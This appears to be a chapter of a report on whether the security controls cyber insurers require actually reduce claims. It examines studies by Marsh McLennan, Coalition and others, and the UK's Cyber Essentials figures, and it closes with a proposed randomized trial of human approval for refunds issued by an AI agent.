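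Business insurers cannot yet repeat what cyber insurers did after 2020. CSIS describes them as regulating AI "by withdrawal", meaning they exclude AI losses instead of setting standards for covering them. A company whose policy excludes AI gets no reward from its insurer for making its chatbot safer. Insurers that do sell AI cover can set conditions, but few companies need to buy it, and a customer that finds the conditions too strict can go without.

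## Whether the required controls led to fewer claims

Insurers probably sped up the adoption of multi-factor authentication (MFA) and a few other security controls after 2020, but this would have prevented losses only if the controls work. Brokers, insurers and academics have tried to test whether they do by comparing companies with and without a given control. Most of the results favor the controls, though by very different amounts. They are hard to interpret because the two groups also differ in size, how often criminals attack them and how well they are run.

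### How a useful control can look harmful

In this invented example, the control helps both large and small firms.

| Firms | Number | With an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, with the control | 800 | 80 | 10% |
| Large, without it | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Small, with the control | 200 | 2 | 1% |
| Small, without it | 800 | 16 | 2% |
| All with the control | 1,000 | 82 | 8.2% |
| All without it | 1,000 | 46 | 4.6% |

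The control reduces incidents by a third among large firms and by half among small ones. Yet overall, firms with the control have almost twice the incident rate of firms without it, because most firms with the control are large and large firms have far more incidents. A fair comparison uses the same mix of firms. At the rates in the table, the 2,000 firms would have 100 + 10 = 110 incidents if they all had the control and 150 + 20 = 170 if none did. The control therefore prevents about 35% of incidents.

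In *SoK* (2021), a review of research on cyber risk, Woods and Böhme show how simple comparisons can link more security spending, or more diligent software updates, to more break-ins. They argue that a study also has to measure threat (how hard attackers try) and exposure (how much a company has for them to attack). Studies that account for both do find that security matters.

A company's exposure to attack can matter far more than its security. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, cites a study of web hosting companies in which the number of internet addresses and domains a company managed explained 71% of the variation in criminal abuse of its network. Dozens of security measures explained another 3%.

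Simple comparisons can also make a control look more effective than it is. A company with MFA probably also has tested backups and a competent IT department, so a study of MFA alone will measure the combined effect of all three. The same review reports that 69% of ransomware victims with MFA paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. MFA doesn't help a company recover its files, so the difference probably reflects how well the companies were run.

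### Marsh McLennan's questionnaires

*Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by Marsh McLennan, the parent company of the broker Marsh, matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims from November 2020 to November 2021. It also counted notices, in which a client tells its insurer about an event that has not led to an insured loss. Cyber insurers commonly require 12 categories of control. The paper tested the nine that Marsh McLennan expected to affect the number of events, which left out backups and two others.

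For each yes-or-no question, the researchers calculated

signal strength = *P*(event | answered "no") / *P*(event | answered "yes")

A value of 2 means that companies without the control had events twice as often as companies with it. These are some of the results:

| Control | Signal strength | Companies that said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardening: tools that enforce secure settings on every system | 5.58 | 96% |
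| A tool that manages administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced endpoint security, an early form of endpoint detection and response (EDR) | 2.23 | 82% |
| Fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Fake phishing emails to staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |

Hardening ranked first by a wide margin, but its signal strength rests on the 4% of companies that said they lacked it. Across the whole study, 9.6% of companies had an event. If that rate applies to the same companies, about 45% of those without hardening had an event within the year, compared with 8% of the others. Marsh McLennan doesn't state how many companies it studied. If there were 500, only 20 would have lacked hardening, and about nine of those would have had an event. With numbers that small, chance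 alone could put the signal strength anywhere from about 3 to 8. Companies that admit they can't enforce basic settings probably have other weaknesses too, and the study looked at each control on its own, so it can't separate their effects.

Marsh McLennan's analysis also did not separate industries. Events affected 18.8% of clients in education and 7.0% in manufacturing. Advanced endpoint security was in place at 63% of schools and colleges and 83% of manufacturers, and Marsh McLennan attributes education's high rate to gaps like this. That may be partly right, but if criminals attack schools more often for other reasons, the schools would add many events to the group without the control and make endpoint security look more effective than it is.

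Insurers may also have refused cover to companies without MFA, and a company without insurance can't make a claim. If the study included any of those companies, it would have counted them as having no MFA and no event. An insurer that did accept a company without MFA may have had some other reason to think it was safe. Either of these would make MFA look less useful than it is.

Companies answer the questionnaires themselves, and false or careless "yes" answers shrink the measured effect by putting unprotected companies in the protected group. Suppose a control halves the chance of an event from 10% to 5%, but a fifth of the companies that claim to have it don't. The "yes" group then has an event rate of 6%, and the measured signal strength is 1.67 instead of 2.

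Marsh McLennan announced a "direct link" between the controls and lower risk in its press release, but its calculations show correlations, some of which are probably causal. Marsh also sells insurance and security advice, so it may have an interest in finding that the controls work. However, its top-ranked control was not one of the three that insurers had mentioned most, which were endpoint detection and response, multi-factor authentication and tight management of administrator accounts.

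### MFA for one account and for a whole company

MFA protects individual accounts very well. According to the review of 18 studies, Microsoft found that it cut the risk of break-ins to its customers' accounts by 99%. Google found that prompts on a user's own device stopped 94% of attacks that began with phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. Both companies were evaluating their own products, and the claims data show no effect nearly that large.

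In Marsh McLennan's study, requiring MFA had a signal strength of 1.25 for remote logins, 0.85 for administrators and 0.84 for sensitive data. Taken literally, the score for administrators means that companies with this requirement had events about 18% more often than those without it. Marsh McLennan interprets this as no discernible effect, but the same result could also arise if companies that expect attacks are more likely to adopt MFA, as in the example of large and small firms. Companies that required MFA for all three had about 31% fewer events than those that had not adopted these measures.

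Daniel Woods, who now works for the insurer Coalition, found no measurable company-level benefit from MFA in Coalition's claims, according to Team Cymru's podcast summary, *Coalition's Daniel Woods on What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Security Controls*. He attributes this to accounts left without MFA, such as an automated account that can't use it or the account of an executive who refused to enroll. If a company has 200 accounts and each independently has a 99% chance of being properly protected, the chance that all of them are is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The other 87% of such companies would truthfully tell an insurer that they use MFA and still have at least one account without it.

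Woods also read investigators' reports on insured attacks, and they support this explanation. According to Team Cymru's *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, about half of the ransomware attacks began at a firewall or a virtual private network (VPN), which lets staff connect from outside. In 40% to 60% of those cases, the attacker used a stolen password, typically where the company did not enforce MFA. In most of the rest, the attacker exploited a software flaw that the company had not fixed.

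MFA also can't prevent every kind of claim. Woods estimates that about 60% of Coalition's incidents are frauds in which someone tricks an employee into sending money, 20% are break-ins to business email and 20% are ransomware. If MFA halved the email break-ins and ransomware but had no effect on the frauds, total claims would fall by only 20%. An insurer that wants to know whether MFA works should therefore count the claims MFA could have prevented separately from the rest.

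By 2025, few companies without MFA were left to compare. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that 90% to 100% of the companies in Marsh's updated study used MFA. The update therefore compared kinds of MFA. Phishing-resistant MFA was associated with a 9% lower chance of a breach, according to Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025).

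Hardening still ranked first in that update. Companies that regularly rehearse their response to an attack were 13% less likely to have a serious event. Marsh McLennan had left response planning out of its 2023 tests because it did not expect planning to affect the number of events. It suggests that planning encourages better security generally. A simpler explanation is that well-run companies hold rehearsals and also contain small incidents before they become claims. If so, good management alone may account for a reduction of about 13% in this kind of comparison. The reductions associated with better MFA (9%) and with each additional quarter of computers covered by EDR (10%) are no larger than that.

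### What outside scans add

A scan of a company's systems from the internet doesn't depend on what the company says about itself. It is dated, so a researcher can check that a weakness existed before the attack. But it covers only the parts of the network that are reachable from the internet.

In 2022 Marsh McLennan and Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings based on such scans, compared the ratings with cyber claims from November 2018 to June 2021. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* reports that Bitsight's overall score predicted claims best, followed by one part of that score, how quickly a company installed security fixes. A study with the rival rating company SecurityScorecard also ranked the speed of fixes second. The agreement is encouraging, although both rating companies benefit if their scores predict claims.

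The insurers Coalition and At-Bay have published more specific results from their own customers. The review and the two Team Cymru accounts give these:

| What the insurer compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Software that its maker no longer supports (Coalition) | 3.69 times as likely to claim |
| A Cisco ASA firewall exposed to the internet (Coalition) | 5 times as likely |
| A Fortinet device exposed to the internet (Coalition) | 3 times as likely |
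| At least one critical flaw left unfixed (Coalition) | 33% more likely |
| Microsoft's email server on the company's own premises, for companies with over $100 million in revenue (Coalition) | 260% more likely |
| The same server against Google's cloud email (At-Bay) | 0.19% of customers claimed, against 0.07% |

The firewall figures probably reflect the size of the companies that own firewalls as well as the danger of the devices. A company that runs its own firewall usually has an office network and a good number of staff, while many of the companies without one are tiny. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* cites an analysis by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re in which revenue predicted claims better than any other variable. Coalition's email comparison avoids part of this problem because it covers only large companies. The investigators' reports are independent evidence that the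 firewalls are a danger, since they show attackers getting in through them.

The review concludes that the evidence is strongest for two routine tasks, blocking unnecessary outside access and installing fixes quickly. It also concludes that how well a company runs a control matters more than whether it has one. This is a problem for insurers that rely on a yes-or-no form, which records only whether the control exists.

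### Firms that buy security after an attack

Many companies improve their security after an attack. In a later survey, these companies will have both strong security and a recent incident, which can make it look as though the security caused the incident.

Gandal, Riordan and Bublil, in *A New Approach to Quantifying Reducing and Insuring Cyber Risk*, assembled data on just under 1,000 small and medium UK firms, covering weaknesses in their systems, attempted attacks by email, precautions and data breaches. They found meaningful correlations between breaches and the other variables. But the data describe each firm at a single time, so they can't show whether a precaution came before or after a breach. The researchers call the analysis preliminary in the paper's title.

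An Israeli government survey allowed a better test. Firms had to answer it by law, and 81% did. In *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, Gandal, Moore and colleagues used the answers of 993 firms that knew about security guidance the government had issued in June 2017. In the raw data, firms with more controls had more incidents, so the researchers compared firms that said they had fully followed the guidance with firms that had followed it partly or not at all. The guidance was at least a year and a half old when the survey's reporting period began, so the firms that followed it had probably added controls before the incidents they reported.

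| | Followed the guidance fully (384 firms) | Partly or not at all (609 firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of controls, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Had to deal with an attack in the past year | 42% | 49% |

The firms that followed the guidance had 1.1 more controls, and their chance of an incident was 7 percentage points lower. Dividing the second figure by the first gives a drop of about 6 points for each extra control. This method, called instrumental variables, uses only the differences in security that go with some outside influence, here the guidance, and ignores differences that firms created in response to attacks. The full model also accounts for size, industry and use of cloud services. In it, a large firm that uses cloud services has an 81% chance of an incident with 13 controls and a 58% chance with 18. For the riskiest firms, adopting six basic controls, including MFA and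 prompt updates, lowers the chance from 80% to 42%.

The method assumes that following the guidance affects incidents only through the number of controls. That is doubtful, because a firm that works through a document of more than 140 pages is probably careful in ways the survey didn't count. The researchers themselves treat following the guidance as a sign of vigilance. Some of the apparent effect of the controls is therefore probably due to general care. The 7-point gap also has a margin of error of about 6 points, so chance may explain part of it. The survey also counted attempted attacks that a firm's staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm, so most of these incidents would never have become claims.

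### The basis of Britain's 92% figure

Cyber Essentials is a British government scheme that certifies organizations with five basic kinds of control, such as firewalls, secure settings and prompt updates. In an October 2024 speech, the minister Feryal Clark said that certified organizations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim, and presented this as proof that the scheme improves security.

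Anne W, an official at the National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *A decade of Cyber Essentials* (2024) that the data behind the figure belong to the provider of the free insurance that comes with the certificate. IASME, which runs the scheme, had announced the figure in its *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024* (2024), about seven weeks before the speech. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the government commissioned, gives an earlier version of the figure, reporting that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims in 2022 than organizations with the same policy but no certificate. None of these accounts states how many policies or claims were involved.

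Comparing customers with the same policy helps, but the two groups got it in different ways. Certified organizations with yearly turnover under £20 million can get it free, with cover of up to £25,000. The others presumably paid for it, and people who choose to pay for insurance often have some reason to expect a loss.

Certified organizations may also claim elsewhere. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says that an organization can't claim on two policies, and some of those Pye Tait Consulting interviewed valued the free cover as an addition to their existing insurance. Suppose that a group of 1,000 certified organizations and a group of 1,000 uncertified ones each have 20 losses in a year. The uncertified group claims for all 20. In the certified group, 12 victims claim on a larger policy from another insurer and four forget that they have the free cover. The other four claim on it, which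 is 80% fewer claims than in the uncertified group, even though certification made no difference to security.

Certified organizations are also unusual. *Trickle-down cyber economics*, in The Record, reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organizations are certified, or fewer than 1%. Most of those surveyed by Pye Tait Consulting thought they would very likely have put the controls in place anyway. But 35% said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Those organizations had less choice, so their claims would be better evidence than claims from organizations that volunteered.

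The government's evaluation also relies on a 2015 study that found the controls stopped 99% of internet-based vulnerabilities. According to the review of 18 studies, the researchers used four hypothetical companies and 200 random software flaws. But real attackers use only about 5% of known flaws, and they pick those that work. Cyber Essentials probably prevents some claims, because the attacks it targets are common and the controls against them are well understood. But the published data can't show whether the true reduction is 90% or 20%.

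### Falling claim frequency and the choice of customers

Insurers sometimes cite their own claims as evidence that their customers have become more secure. Coalition's *2025 Cyber Claims Report* (2025) reported a fall in claim frequency and described frequency and severity as strong indicators of organizations' security. Risk & Insurance reported that a year later, frequency was up 3% but the average claim was smaller, which Coalition credited to better security and faster response.

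An insurer can lower its claim frequency without making any company safer. Suppose it has 800 customers with a 1% yearly chance of a claim and 200 with a 5% chance. It expects 8 + 10 = 18 claims, a frequency of 1.8%. If it refuses to renew the 200 and replaces them with 200 customers who have a 1% chance, the frequency falls to 1.0%. The refused companies have as many incidents as before, but those incidents now appear in another insurer's records or in none. Raising the retention would also reduce the number of claims.

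The same caution applies to comparisons between insurers. Coalition said its policyholders had 64% fewer claims than the market average, according to meeting minutes published by NAIC (2024). Coalition's claim frequency is about 1.5% a year, which would put the market average at about 4%, far above the 0.77% in NAIC's 2023 data. Coalition may have left out the small cyber additions to other policies that NAIC counts. Even then, part of the 64% difference could come from Coalition choosing safer customers. Coalition also scans customers' systems and warns them about dangerous flaws, which plausibly prevents some attacks.

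To tell whether claims fell because customers' security improved or because it chose safer customers, an insurer could follow everyone it covered in one year, including those it later dropped, and count their incidents in later years. It would have to ignore losses below the highest retention used in the period, so that changes in the retention didn't affect the count. For the companies it dropped, it could check public breach notices, though these would miss attacks that exposed no personal data.

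### Designs that would settle the matter

Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, have proposed matching insurers' application data with their claims. Marsh McLennan did this for its own clients, and its study shows that a better version would need to use only answers that date from before the claim, compare companies of similar size and industry, and check a sample of the answers. Auto insurers' researchers took similar steps when they compared cars with and without automatic braking. A cyber version should also record costs, because a control such as backups might reduce the loss from a breach without preventing any attacks. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that the median yearly loss from a breach rose 15-fold in 15 years, to nearly $3 million.

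Staggered deadlines can remove the difference between careful and careless companies, which matching can't fully do however good the data. They work for the same reason as the renewal dates discussed earlier. An insurer that wants to require a control could randomly give half its customers a deadline this year and the other half a deadline next year, then compare the two groups' claims between the two deadlines. The comparison should include everyone in each group, whether or not they complied.

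Such a test needs many customers. Suppose the deadline raises the share of companies with MFA from 50% to 90%, MFA cuts claims by 30%, and the claim rate is 1.5% without the deadline. The claim rate in the group with the early deadline would then fall by only about 14%, to 1.29%, because half the companies already had MFA and a tenth never adopt it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the insurer would need to follow about 48,000 companies in each group for a year. Coalition's 100,000 policyholders would be just enough. If none of the companies had MFA at the start and all of one group adopted it, about 10,000 in each group would be enough. It is therefore best to run a test before most customers have the control, which is no longer possible for MFA.

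Another option is to give the control for free to companies chosen at random. Woods told Team Cymru that companies don't want to be in the group that goes without it. He also said that a security control isn't like an injection, which gives everyone the same dose, because its effect depends on who sets it up and maintains it. A waiting list could meet the first objection, since every company would eventually get the control. As for the second, the trial would measure the control's effect when ordinary companies install it as well or as badly as they normally would, which is what an insurer needs to know.

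A government-funded program in Britain might have allowed such a trial. IASME reports that it gave 311 small organizations in selected sectors free help to reach the higher level of Cyber Essentials, which includes independent testing. If more had applied than the program could help, it could have chosen among them by lot. But at a 1.5% claim rate, 311 organizations would make fewer than five claims a year on average, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The trial would have to count something more common, such as unfixed security flaws visible from outside or accounts that criminals broke into.

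Requirements set by other companies can also provide evidence. St. James's Place, a wealth manager that requires the higher certificate throughout its network of partner firms, told IASME that security incidents had fallen by about 80%. This is a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed in the same period could have contributed to the fall. Randomly assigning the partner firms different deadlines would have produced much stronger evidence.

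### An equivalent test of an AI safeguard

Suppose an insurer is considering a rule that a person must approve every refund over $500 before a policyholder's AI agent issues it. The insurer would first have to define approval, since the hotel chain's employee in the earlier example also approved every large refund, spending nine seconds on each. It could use the agent's logs to check how long each approval took instead of relying on a form.

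Random assignment is much easier here than in cyber insurance, as it was in the earlier comparison of a chatbot with human staff. A company can send half its refund requests through the new approval step and half through the old process. If the agent makes a costly error in 1 of every 1,000 requests and the safeguard halves that rate, the company needs about 47,000 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The hotel chain, with 90,000 requests a year, could almost run this test on its own in a year. Someone would have to check every request in both groups the same way, because checking one group more closely would find more errors there.

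The trial should count wrong refunds and harm to customers as well as claims, because some measures reduce claims without reducing harm, such as a notice that the chatbot may be wrong or a contract that makes it harder to sue. An insurer that looked only at its claims files would judge these measures effective.

Such a trial measures everyday errors at one company with one model. If the next model makes half as many errors, the same approval step will prevent fewer of them and may no longer be worth the staff time. Deliberate attacks are harder to test, because criminals who learn about the $500 limit will request amounts just below it. A trial would also show little about rare failures of a shared model.

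AI insurers cover far too few companies to test the effect of the requirement itself, as opposed to the safeguard. At the invented rate of 3 claims per 1,000 policy-years, an insurer would need about 16,000 companies in each group for a year to show that a requirement halves claims. The insurer could instead test the steps separately, by staggering deadlines to see whether the requirement changes what customers do and running trials inside a few large companies to see whether the safeguard prevents errors. It would then have to work out from its own files how often such errors become claims and how much those claims cost.
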